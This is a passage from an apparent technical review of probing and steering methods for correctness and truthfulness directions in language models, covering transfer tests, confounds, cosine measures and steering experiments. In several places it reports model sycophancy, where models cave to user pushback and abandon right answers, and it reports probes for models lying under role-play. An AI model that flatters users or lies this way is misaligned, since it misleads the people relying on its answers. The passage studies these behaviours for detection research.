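Transfer can also depend on where the researcher reads the activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The labels record whether a supplied statement is true, not whether a model succeeded at a task, but the same questions about transfer arise.

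At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on these statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A direction that represents whether the city and country belong together would produce this result, because that association makes a positive statement true and a negated one false. From the middle layers onwards, the probes worked on both positive and negated statements. A researcher who tested only positive statements would have seen nearly perfect scores from layer 4 and could easily have chosen a layer where the direction did not represent truth.

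Probes failed to transfer to more complex statements even at later layers. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the harder tasks in their data also have longer statements, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

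Transfer from arithmetic to facts was surprisingly good. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on three sets of factual statements. When the prompt asked the model whether each statement was correct, the average rose to 1.00, and a probe trained on sums with two operations reached 0.96. However, these prompts end just before the model gives its verdict, so the probe may have learned to detect whether the model was about to say that the statement was correct. Any two tasks with this prompt would share that property.

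### What a small cosine means

Several papers explain failed transfer by showing that directions from different tasks are nearly perpendicular. Most pairs of Azizian and colleagues' probes had cosines below 0.5, so they could be as little as about 60 degrees apart. The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so the cosine accounted for only about a third of the variation in transfer.

In the first version of *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) made the stronger claim that models store different kinds of correctness in nearly independent parts of activation space. They computed directions from the mean activation differences between supplied right and wrong answers on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, all the cosines between these directions were about 0.15 or smaller.

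The transfer results in that version didn't fit this conclusion well. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing answers to the biology questions with the ARC direction was 20.4 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most probable answer. The direction learned from biology itself gave no improvement. The biology direction came from a small set of examples, and noise in an estimated direction shrinks its cosine with any other. If two estimates of the same direction each contain as much noise as signal, their cosine is about 0.5.

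The current version, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, covers 12 models and revises the claim. In this version, directions from different knowledge benchmarks are similar, and only those from TruthfulQA are nearly orthogonal to the rest.

TruthfulQA is an unusual test because many of its wrong answers are popular misconceptions. On ordinary questions, the right answer is often also the most plausible, while on TruthfulQA a wrong answer may be more plausible. Suppose we write each direction as (correctness, plausibility), and ordinary questions give (1, 1) while TruthfulQA gives (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal even though they have the same correctness component. Nobody has shown that this explains the result, but it shows that orthogonal directions don't rule out a shared representation of correctness.

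Cosines between probes are even harder to interpret, because a probe's weights can differ greatly without much effect on its scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) then give scores that mostly agree, and their weighted cosine is 0.83, even though their ordinary cosine of −0.8 suggests that they nearly oppose each other.

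In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it seems, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of the probes was trained on the target task and separated its classes almost perfectly. Any probe whose scores correlate with that probe's scores should also separate the classes well. The result is a good reason to distrust ordinary cosines between probes, but it doesn't identify what the probes have in common.

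### A consistent direction for the wrong property

In the first version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the activation for the right answer. As a control, they also subtracted the activation for the question alone from the activation for the right answer. This second direction was about three to five times as consistent across questions, measured by the length of the average difference relative to its spread.

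The "no answer" direction was nearly useless for picking correct answers. In three small models, choosing whichever of four answers scored highest along it gave 26% to 35% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives about 25%. The direction found by subtracting wrong answers gave 45% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the "no answer" direction mainly represents the presence of an answer, which right and wrong answers share. At one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, however, the two directions had a cosine of 0.99, and the "no answer" direction reached 58%.

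A direction that represents whether an answer is present would probably be similar in any question-answering task. So directions learned from many questions or tasks could agree without representing correctness. To show that a direction represents correctness, researchers also need to check that it separates right answers from wrong ones.

Transfer can also fail because the format of the answers differs. Armstrong and colleagues used the ARC direction, learned from short supplied answers, to choose among five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for perfect choices. They attribute this result to the model's answers being longer and more varied in form than the supplied ones.

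### Directions that are partly shared

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of the debate are right, because a model can have some directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than most models in this literature, and covered five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements.

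Probes trained on any one kind generalised well to the others. But they did poorly on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They also did poorly when a prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on these role-play cases scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It had probably learned something related to literal truth, but with the sign reversed because true statements were labelled as lies.

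How far a direction transfers also depends on the model's training. Probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, which had only been trained to predict text. In the chat versions, the AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.59.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it worked well on all of them. They conclude that a general direction exists even where probes trained on single domains fail to find it. They then removed the general directions and trained new probes on each domain separately. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others, which is evidence for domain-specific directions.

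The evidence for the general direction is weaker, because a sum of unrelated directions can also separate successes from failures in every domain. Suppose success shifts activations by four standard deviations along one axis in mathematics and by four along a perpendicular axis in film questions. A direction halfway between them separates the groups by 2.8 standard deviations in both tasks, for an AUROC of 0.98, even though the tasks have no success direction in common. Azizian and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because one probe trained on all seven tasks worked about as well as the sum of seven separate probes.

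Ying and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their steering results in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for right answers to factual questions on average, while steering along the general direction slightly decreased it. In their view, the general direction may combine several domain-specific ones, some of which don't help with facts.

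Testing a jointly trained probe on a task left out of its training avoids this problem. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one dataset transferred with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66, while jointly trained probes reached 0.73 to 0.91 on left-out datasets in instruction-tuned models. Azizian and colleagues saw large drops in the same kind of test. The difference may come from the tasks, since Cho and colleagues used supplied answers and no mathematics problems. The evidence so far suggests that joint training can recover a direction that generalises among related question sets, but does not reliably recover one that covers both factual recall and arithmetic.

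### Confounds in transfer tests

A confound specific to one dataset can make a direction fail elsewhere, and removing it should then improve transfer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such a confound by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's own answers and trained a small neural network to predict whether the added word was accurate. Right and wrong answers each appeared equally often with "True" and "False", so neither the answer nor the added word alone could predict the label.

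Bhandari and colleagues trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other datasets, using three models. The new probes outperformed ordinary correctness probes in five of the six tests, by about 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes did better for two of the three models, as one would expect if they relied partly on features specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, which the researchers acknowledge could have affected the comparison.

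The balancing is also weaker than they suggest. If 70% of short answers are right, then "True" after a short answer is accurate 70% of the time, and "False" only 30%. A neural network can learn this combination of length and added word without any information about correctness, although a linear probe that read only those two features could not. The model's judgement of its answer isn't balanced either, since "True" will usually be accurate after an answer that the model rates as correct.

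Self-judgement is the clearest known case of a confound that transfers to other tasks. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* showed this in tests between mathematics and film questions.

A researcher can check for simpler confounds by training a classifier on the wording of the source task and testing it, unchanged, on the target task. This adapts what Garg calls *floors*, which are baselines that don't use activations. If the classifier transfers as well as the probe, shared wording may explain the probe's transfer.

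### How to read a transfer result

| Result on the new task | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction works | Something linked to success has a similar direction in both tasks | The target, or a confound common to both tasks |
| The direction fails, but one trained on the new task works | The original direction is not general | A task-specific representation of the target, or a confound in either task |
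| Both directions fail | Little about the original direction | No linear signal, too little data, or the wrong layer or token |
| The direction ranks answers backwards | It carries information, but its link to success has reversed | A confound whose gap has changed sign, or reversed labels |
| A jointly trained direction works only on its training tasks | One direction can separate all of those tasks | A sum of unrelated task-specific directions |

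Transfer is more informative when the suspected confound no longer accompanies success in the new task. In the worked example, applying the original direction to only hard questions would lower its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.58, because only checking could still help it separate successes from failures. For self-judgement, cases where the model's verdict conflicts with the truth serve the same purpose.

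## Steering tests that did not improve accuracy

Most of the evidence so far comes from reading activations, which can't show whether pushing them along a direction would make the model succeed more often. Steering tests this directly. If a push corrects more answers than it makes wrong, the model's success depends in some way on what the push changed.

Some steering experiments raise accuracy, but many don't, and a null result can have several causes. The direction may be wrong. In the worked example, it mostly represents easiness, and moving a hard question's activation in that direction doesn't make the question easier. The push may come at the wrong layer, or after the model has made its mistake. It may also be too weak to change the answers, or so strong that it garbles them.

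The model may also not use the property that the direction represents. Its activations could record that the working has gone wrong without that record affecting what it writes next. Steering would then change the record without making the answers more accurate.

### Making a null result informative

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 TriviaQA questions each. They computed the mean difference in activations between right and wrong answers and added multiples of it at one layer, at the last prompt token. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength.

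They give two explanations, which their test can't separate. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or the push may have been the wrong size or applied in the wrong place. A third possible explanation is that the models didn't know the answers. GPT-2 Small got only 13% of the questions right, and a push along one direction can't supply a fact the model never learned. The correction rate of exactly zero is also odd, because a push that changes many answers should make a few of them right by luck. These pushes may have hardly changed the answers or turned them into nonsense.

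Liu (2026) ruled out more of these explanations in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. The study focused on medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, so the remaining failures were probably not due to a lack of knowledge. A probe at the best layer distinguished these failures, which Liu calls "overthinking", from right answers with 81.5% accuracy.

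Liu then steered in 29 ways on a test set of 1,273 questions, varying the direction, layers and strength. None of these reliably raised accuracy. Steering with directions matched to the type of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.4.

Three checks make this result more informative. Steering along a refusal direction had its expected effect, so the code worked. In the settings that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of answers, so it wasn't too weak. Deleting the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to use something along the overthinking direction.

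A success-minus-failure direction may represent something other than correctness. Liu steered along the component shared by all types of failure, which is close to an ordinary success-minus-failure direction. Accuracy fell by 12.1 points, and the answers shifted towards one of the option letters, similar to the label preference Yuan and Vlachos found. Liu attributes the drop to the direction overlapping with computation the task needs, but acknowledges that the direction could itself be necessary for correct reasoning.

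Liu also argues that a true gain of 2.5 points would almost certainly have appeared in at least one of 29 settings. This overstates the evidence because the settings aren't independent tests. They share most of their questions and many of their directions. A small neural network trained to adjust the activations, instead of adding a fixed vector, did raise accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). The activations may therefore contain usable information that adding a fixed vector can't exploit.

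### A search game with exact labels

Trying every layer, token and steering strength takes too much computing in a model with billions of parameters, but the number-puzzle model that Nwadike and colleagues trained from scratch has only 3 million. The puzzle, ChainSearch, is based on the numbers round of the television show *Countdown*. The player gets six numbers and must make a target between 100 and 999 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them. The player can use each number at most once, and every result must be a positive whole number.

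The model writes down each move and the numbers left after it, and it can go back to an earlier position. Here is a shortened version of a training example with the target 248:

| Move | Numbers left |
|---|---|
| Start | 3, 7, 7, 8, 10, 75 |
| 3 × 75 = 225 | 7, 7, 8, 10, 225 |
| 10 + 225 = 235 | 7, 7, 8, 235 |
| Go back to the start | 3, 7, 7, 8, 10, 75 |
| 10 + 75 = 85 | 3, 7, 7, 8, 85 |
| 3 × 85 = 255 | 7, 7, 8, 255 |
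| 255 − 7 = 248 | 7, 8, 248 |

After the second move, the remaining numbers are 7, 7, 8 and 235. No combination of them makes 248, so the model has to backtrack before it reaches its final answer, 3 × (10 + 75) − 7. Activations at the second move therefore get the label "unreachable" if the label is based on the current position, but "correct" if it is based on the final answer.

A program can determine exactly whether the target can still be reached by trying every combination of the remaining numbers, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning or on whether the model later recovers from a bad move. Judging positions by eye is unreliable. Nwadike and colleagues describe 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for the target 425, although 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) = 425. The mistake may affect only their example, but if the computed labels contain similar errors, some positions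 labelled as failures are successes.

Even with exact labels, a reachability direction could partly represent a confound, such as how many solutions the puzzle has or how many numbers are left. A position with more numbers left offers more ways to reach the target.

The model first learned from about 7 million traces of random search, then from 808,033 traces generated by a search algorithm. It solved 71% of new puzzles whose targets did not appear in the training puzzles. Nwadike and colleagues then looked for directions in its attention heads, residual stream and feedforward networks, at several kinds of token.

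The steering vectors came from three methods. The first uses a probe's weights, and the second uses the difference between the mean activations for successes and failures. The third, *direct optimisation*, freezes the model and adjusts a vector to maximise the probability of a correct final answer when the vector is added to the activations. It doesn't compare successes with failures, so it can find a useful vector even if the other two methods pick up a confound.

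Probes could predict the final result better than chance early in the trace, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. That final AUROC is less impressive than it looks, because by then the trace usually shows whether the model has reached the target. The labels for reachability and for the final answer also gave different directions. The cosines between their mean differences were only about 0.5 even in the attention heads, where they agreed best.

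Steering changed few final answers, and it changed them both ways. These are three of the settings, each tested on 256 puzzles:

| Direction added to attention heads | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

At a success rate of 71%, the model would fail about 74 of the 256 puzzles, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Steering with the mean difference produced a net gain of one puzzle. A rough 95% interval for that gain runs from −1.9 to 2.7 percentage points, so steering may have a small benefit in this setting but probably not a large one.

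Nwadike and colleagues also reversed the direction, steered randomly chosen heads, and repeated the steering before every move. None of these changes consistently improved accuracy, and more frequent steering mainly turned right answers into wrong ones. Steering did affect the model's behaviour, because it changed how long the traces were and how often the model backtracked. It is harder to rule out that the steering strength was poorly chosen. The published comparison of strengths used only 16 puzzles per setting, so one puzzle changes accuracy by about six percentage points, and the best strength could easily have looked like a poor one.

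The failure of direct optimisation is the most informative result, because a confound in the success labels can't explain it. But the training kept each trace fixed and raised only the probability of a correct answer at the end, whereas the steering test required the model to write a new trace. The right next move differs from puzzle to puzzle, so one vector can't encode them all. At most, it could change something general, such as how readily the model backtracks. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an all-purpose "reason correctly" vector in this small model, but the model may still use information about reachability when it chooses a move.

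### Programs that pass or fail their tests

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* also tested steering, in models that write code by diffusion. These models work on many positions at once over several steps, so a signal that the program is wrong could appear while much of it can still change. Each steering direction was the mean difference in activations between passing and failing attempts at the same problem.

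The table gives results for DiffuCoder, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 30 programming tasks. The *optimised direction* started from the mean difference, and training then adjusted it to make the text of reference solutions more probable.

| Push at every position of the response | Programs that passed | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Towards passing | 14 | 24 |
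| Towards failing | 5 | 16 |
| Random direction | 15 | 22 |
| Random direction, reversed | 14 | 24 |
| Optimised direction | 5 | 9 |
| Optimised direction, reversed | 15 | 27 |

Steering towards "passing" didn't help, but steering towards "failing" did far more damage than steering in a random direction. A separate experiment showed the same asymmetry. The pass rate was 43.3% without steering, 42.9% on average with random directions, 38.8% with steering towards passing and 29.8% with steering towards failing.

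The direction therefore has some connection to what makes programs work, and it may partly represent well-formed code. Steering towards failure reduced the number of programs that compiled from 26 to 16, and the number that passed also fell by 10. Steering towards success could not make many more programs compile, because 26 of the 30 already did. But the direction can't represent only well-formed code, because the same method also distinguished working programs from broken ones when all of them compiled. Those programs differed by small edits, such as replacing < with <=, and the AUROC was 0.67.

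The paper suggests that knowing only whether code succeeded or failed is not enough to repair it. One program needs a different loop condition and another needs a new algorithm, but both count as failures. A direction averaged over such failures may indicate that a program is wrong without containing the correction.

Optimisation left the direction nearly perpendicular to the mean difference it started from, with a cosine of 0.108, or about 84 degrees. The vector that best separates passing from failing programs may therefore be very different from one that makes correct code more probable. But the optimised vector also failed, so this comparison doesn't show what a useful direction would look like. The optimisation used only 25 steps and two groups of four reference solutions, and as in ChainSearch, it raised the probability of existing text instead of the success of newly written answers.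 Probe-derived directions also failed to raise success in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*.

### Keeping an answer, right or wrong

Steering can change behaviour substantially without changing accuracy. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A model may then abandon a right answer (*caving*) or correct a wrong one.

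Lee used questions that Qwen3-4B had first answered correctly. The direction was the average activation for answers the model went on to keep, minus the average for those it went on to abandon, read just after the challenge. All the kept answers ended up right and all the abandoned ones ended up wrong, so no amount of this kind of data could distinguish keeping an answer from ending up right. That would require questions the model first got wrong, where it has to change its answer to succeed.

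Lee therefore measured the effect of steering on both kinds of question:

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 13.8% | 1.5% |

A direction that represents correctness should have reduced the first figure and raised the second. This direction reduced both to nearly zero, so it represents keeping an answer, whether or not the answer is right. A researcher who measured only caving would have concluded that the steering worked. Random directions of the same size had no systematic effect.

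The two effects nearly cancel in overall accuracy. In Lee's main experiments on MMLU, about 66% of this model's first answers were right. At that rate, the challenge would raise accuracy by 0.7 percentage points without steering (0.34 × 13.8 − 0.66 × 6.1) and by 0.5 points with steering.

Lee also tried steering only when a separate predictor judged that the first answer was right. Some versions also steered the other answers in the opposite direction. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.81, but accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. When Lee used the true labels to decide which answers to steer, accuracy rose by 6.9 points. The direction can therefore improve accuracy, but the information about which answers are right has to come from another source.

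In these tests, the model had to give its final answer immediately after the challenge, and it behaves differently when it can reason first. With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers without any steering. Lee also trained probes on the wrong answers alone, to distinguish those the model kept from those it corrected, and tested whether they predicted which right answers it would keep. The AUROCs were 0.59 to 0.67 with replies of up to 96 tokens, but 0.41 to 0.49 with up to 1,024. The link between caving and self-correction may therefore be much weaker when the model can reason first, and steering might not produce the same trade-off.

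The effect also varied between models. In Qwen3-8B, the direction reduced caving only from 4.8% to 3.2%. In OLMo-2 7B, where Lee allowed steered replies of up to 256 tokens, it did no better than a random direction.

Lee first compared caving and self-correction by the cosine between their mean differences, which was 0.785. The same calculation with shuffled labels gave cosines of 0.6 to 0.9, showing that a large cosine between two directions can be as misleading as a small one, so Lee discarded the measurement.

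### Predicting whether a direction will steer

Steering is unreliable even for behaviours much simpler than correct reasoning. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering often has the opposite of the intended effect, and warned that a steering vector may not correspond to the intended concept.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training examples that predict how well steering will work. They steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. On average, steering made the desired answers more likely, but it made them less likely on about a third of the questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

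Two properties predicted which sets would respond well. The first is agreement, measured by the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of examples. If the differences point in many directions, their average describes few of them well. The second is how far apart the two groups lie along the vector, relative to their spread:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

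Here m₊ and m₋ are the means of the two groups' positions along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. Sets with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that steering moved the wrong way.

Braun (2025) extends this work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun found that the less steerable sets were also less separated along directions from logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet these vectors worked about equally well, and mostly on the same sets. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on whether a single direction approximates the model's representation of the behaviour well.

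Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same relationship across six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor of the effect of steering was the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups, with a correlation of 0.76. In simulated activations where the true target direction was known, the same ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions.

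An outcome-labelled direction can separate successes from failures well without being close to its target, because a confound can also produce good separation. In the worked example of easy questions and checked work, d′ along the mean difference is about 2, although the direction is 82 degrees away from checking. The simulation doesn't show that good separation implies closeness to the target, because its two groups differed systematically only in the target, and everything else was noise with the same distribution in both.

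These studies also tested for an easier effect than higher accuracy. They measured whether adding a direction makes the model favour one type of answer over another, such as answers that express a given personality trait. To raise accuracy, adding the same direction has to make the model favour option A on one question and option C on the next, depending on which is correct.

Liu's null result may be partly due to poor separation, since the variance within each group was two to four times as large as the gap between the groups. Poor separation is a less likely explanation for ChainSearch, where the AUROC of 0.94 would correspond to a d′ of about 2.2 if the scores were normally distributed. However, that AUROC comes from probes at the end of the trace, and separation was lower at earlier tokens, where steering could still change the search.

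## Steering tests that improved accuracy

COMPASS, a method from Dutta and colleagues, produced the largest gains from steering along an outcome-labelled direction. It raised Gemma4-12B's accuracy on GSM8K word problems from 49.4% to 88.0%. That gain is too large to be due to chance, but the direction need not represent correctness, because steering can also raise accuracy by changing how the model goes about answering.

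### Choosing heads by the first word

Dutta and colleagues told each model to answer without explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's prompt, for example, ends with "Give me the answer directly." For GSM8K and the MATH benchmark, they took 800 questions that the model got right and 800 that it got wrong. For every attention head, they computed the difference between the mean activations on these two sets at the last prompt token.

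To choose which heads to steer, they compared how right and wrong answers begin. Let p₊ be the distribution of first tokens among right answers and p₋ the distribution among wrong ones. The difference Δp = p₊ − p₋ is positive for tokens that are more common at the start of right answers. The unembedding matrix W_U converts the model's final vector into a score for each token, so the direction

u = W_Uᵀ Δp

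in the residual stream favours those tokens. Each head then gets the score

s = u · (W_O σ θ)

where θ is the head's normalised mean difference, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and W_O is the matrix that writes its output into the residual stream. A high score means that pushing the head along θ should make the model more likely to begin the way its right answers begin. They steered the eight highest-scoring heads in a group of late layers, and used 300 separate questions to choose the layers and the strength of the push.

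| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Tokens without steering | Tokens with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8% | 83.7% | 93 | 143 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0% | 85.7% | 48 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4% | 45.2% | 345 | 515 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2% | 89.8% | 68 | 138 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0% | 90.7% | 22 | 68 |
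| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2% | 77.8% | 250 | 404 |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4% | 88.0% | 67 | 140 |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7% | 79.3% | 3 | 51 |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4% | 79.8% | 347 | 366 |

SVAMP consists of one-step arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose in all nine cases. In a separate run, steering a single head raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.0% to 75.1%.

The choice of heads and the direction both mattered. On MATH-500, Llama scored 45.0% with the full method, 41.1% with eight random heads from the same layers, 39.7% with a random direction in the chosen heads, and 40.8% without steering. However, this pairing of model and benchmark has the smallest gain in the table. Llama solved only 21 more problems with the full method than without steering, and its unsteered score differs by eight problems between this comparison and the table.

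Reversing the direction had a much larger effect. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.9% to 46.8%, below the 65.0% it scored without steering. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 77.6% to 28.0%, compared with 53.8% without steering. Dutta and colleagues believe this confirms that the direction points towards correctness.

### A push to start working

The outputs suggest a simpler explanation, that the direction represents how an answer begins. Right answers tended to start with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign, which opens a formula. In one example, half of 30 sheep give 1 kg of milk a day and the other half give 2 kg. Llama answered "15 kg" without steering. With steering, it began "To find the total milk collected", worked out the two halves separately and got 45 kg.

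The direction may therefore encode starting a derivation, which would be a mediator of success. Suppose a model shows its working on 40% of questions despite the instruction, and gets 90% of those right but only 50% of the others. Its accuracy is 66%, and working appears in 55% of its successes and 12% of its failures, so the mean difference has a large component for working. If steering raises the share of answers with working to 85%, accuracy rises to 84%. These made-up numbers nearly reproduce Llama's result on GSM8K, although the steering adds no information about which answers are right.

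Head selection strengthens this term. The mean differences in most heads could represent question difficulty or something else, but the method keeps the heads where adding the difference promotes the opening words of right answers. The resulting vector will therefore tend to make the model begin its answer with "To".

For Llama, the search for the best layers selected the last of 32. No attention layer follows it, so steering there can affect the model's computation at later tokens only through the tokens it writes. Any gain must therefore come from a change in the text. For Qwen, the search selected the last two of 36 layers, where steering has little opportunity to affect later tokens in any other way.

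The pushes were also large, at 15.7 standard deviations for Llama and 25.5 for Qwen in the published comparison of layers. When there are equal numbers of successes and failures, their average activations can be at most two standard deviations apart. The pushes were therefore at least seven times as large as the gap for Llama and twelve times for Qwen, and they moved activations far beyond the average success.

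Steering also did little better than prompting the models to reason step by step. With that prompt, they scored 83.4% (Llama), 92.3% (Qwen) and 96.1% (Gemma) on GSM8K, and steering exceeded this score only for Llama, by 0.3 points. Steering used fewer tokens, though, so it is useful whatever the direction represents. Dutta and colleagues describe the effect as making the model derive an answer instead of stating one.

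Longer outputs don't fully explain the accuracy gains. Gemma gained 11.4 points on MATH-500 while its average output grew by only 19 tokens, whereas Llama gained only 2.8 points with 170 extra tokens. These averages can hide mixed changes, for example if short answers gain some working while a few very long ones get shorter. Writing out the working also helps little if the model can't do the steps. On HARP, a set of competition problems, steering lengthened Llama's outputs from 366 to 750 tokens but raised its accuracy only from 21.5% to 22.7%.

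Several tests could distinguish a direction for correctness from one for showing working. The simplest is to start the unsteered model's answer with "To" and let it continue. If accuracy rises as much as it does with steering, the direction adds nothing beyond that first word. Researchers could also compare steered and unsteered answers of the same length, or steer a model whose prompt already asks for working, where a direction for correctness should still help.

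Another test would compare the COMPASS vectors with a direction built explicitly for showing working. Dutta and colleagues compared the accuracy of COMPASS with that of Fractional Reasoning, which builds such a direction by contrasting step-by-step prompts with direct ones. On GSM8K, Fractional Reasoning came close to COMPASS for Llama (79.9%) and Qwen (88.3%), but reached only 65.4% for Gemma. Removing the "show working" component from the COMPASS vectors and steering with the remainder would be more informative.

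### Harder controls than a random direction

A random direction is an easy control to beat in steering, as it is in probing. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three controls for mean-difference steering of behaviours:

- random directions of the same length
- directions computed from shuffled labels
- directions scaled to disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the learned direction does

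Across 109 settings, the learned directions moved the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. The third control is the strictest, because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. According to the paper, though, this specificity doesn't make the direction a unique representation of the behaviour. If the labels record outcomes, a direction for making the model show its working would pass all three controls.

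A direction for a plausible rival property is a better control than a random vector. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In Qwen, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of the same length. Three other structured vectors had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, so the comparison with the random vector was not enough to show specificity. In Llama, the intended vector scored 0.824 and none of the comparison vectors scored above 0.085. Because the two models differed, specificity has to be tested in each model.

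Another test in the same paper changed which labels stood for which answers but kept the task the same. Unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match. This suggests that the vectors promoted particular outputs rather than making the model perform the task.

### A shift on TruthfulQA

Cho and colleagues tested steering on misconceptions, where showing working is less likely to matter. They trained a probe on true and false answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions, then added its weight vector at every token while the model answered the other 617. Qwen2-7B's error rate was 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct", a difference of 9.1 points. The same range of pushes changed the error rate by −0.8 points along a random direction and −0.3 points along a perpendicular one.

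The 9.1 points are the difference between the two extremes of steering. Compared with the unsteered error rate of 56%, the improvement was about 4 points, or 25 questions. Across six models, the difference between extremes was 2.8 to 10.0 points. In Gemma-2-2B, the learned direction had an effect of 2.8 points, while a random one had an effect of 3.1 points with the opposite sign.

The grading is also weak, because an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the reference true answers than with the false ones. Many true answers in TruthfulQA deny the premise of the question, so steering a model towards denials could raise its score without making it better informed. When Cho and colleagues had Qwen2-7B grade 300 freely written answers, its grades often differed from the word-overlap grades.

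The direction came from supplied answers, and the signal was much weaker in answers the model wrote itself. On multiple-choice questions, where grading is exact, the detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers that Qwen2-7B generated.

### Erasing a direction

Instead of adding a direction, researchers can remove it. The simplest form of *erasure* subtracts each activation's component along a unit vector v̂:

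h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Cho and colleagues used RLACE, which looks for the projection that best hides a label from a linear classifier. In five models, erasure lowered the classifiers' AUROCs from between 0.77 and 0.94 to between 0.48 and 0.51. They conclude that the erased subspace is necessary for detecting correctness.

That conclusion concerns the classifier. The model itself might never use the information the classifier relied on, and if so, erasing that information would leave the model's answers unchanged. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the alternative, *amnesic probing*, which erases the information, keeps the model running, and measures the change in its behaviour rather than the drop in the probe's accuracy.

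*Decodability is Not Causality* tests a direction that separates true from false statements by removing it at one layer. This changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for removing random sparse-autoencoder features. The model therefore uses some information along that direction, but the test doesn't show whether that information is truth or something else, such as familiarity.

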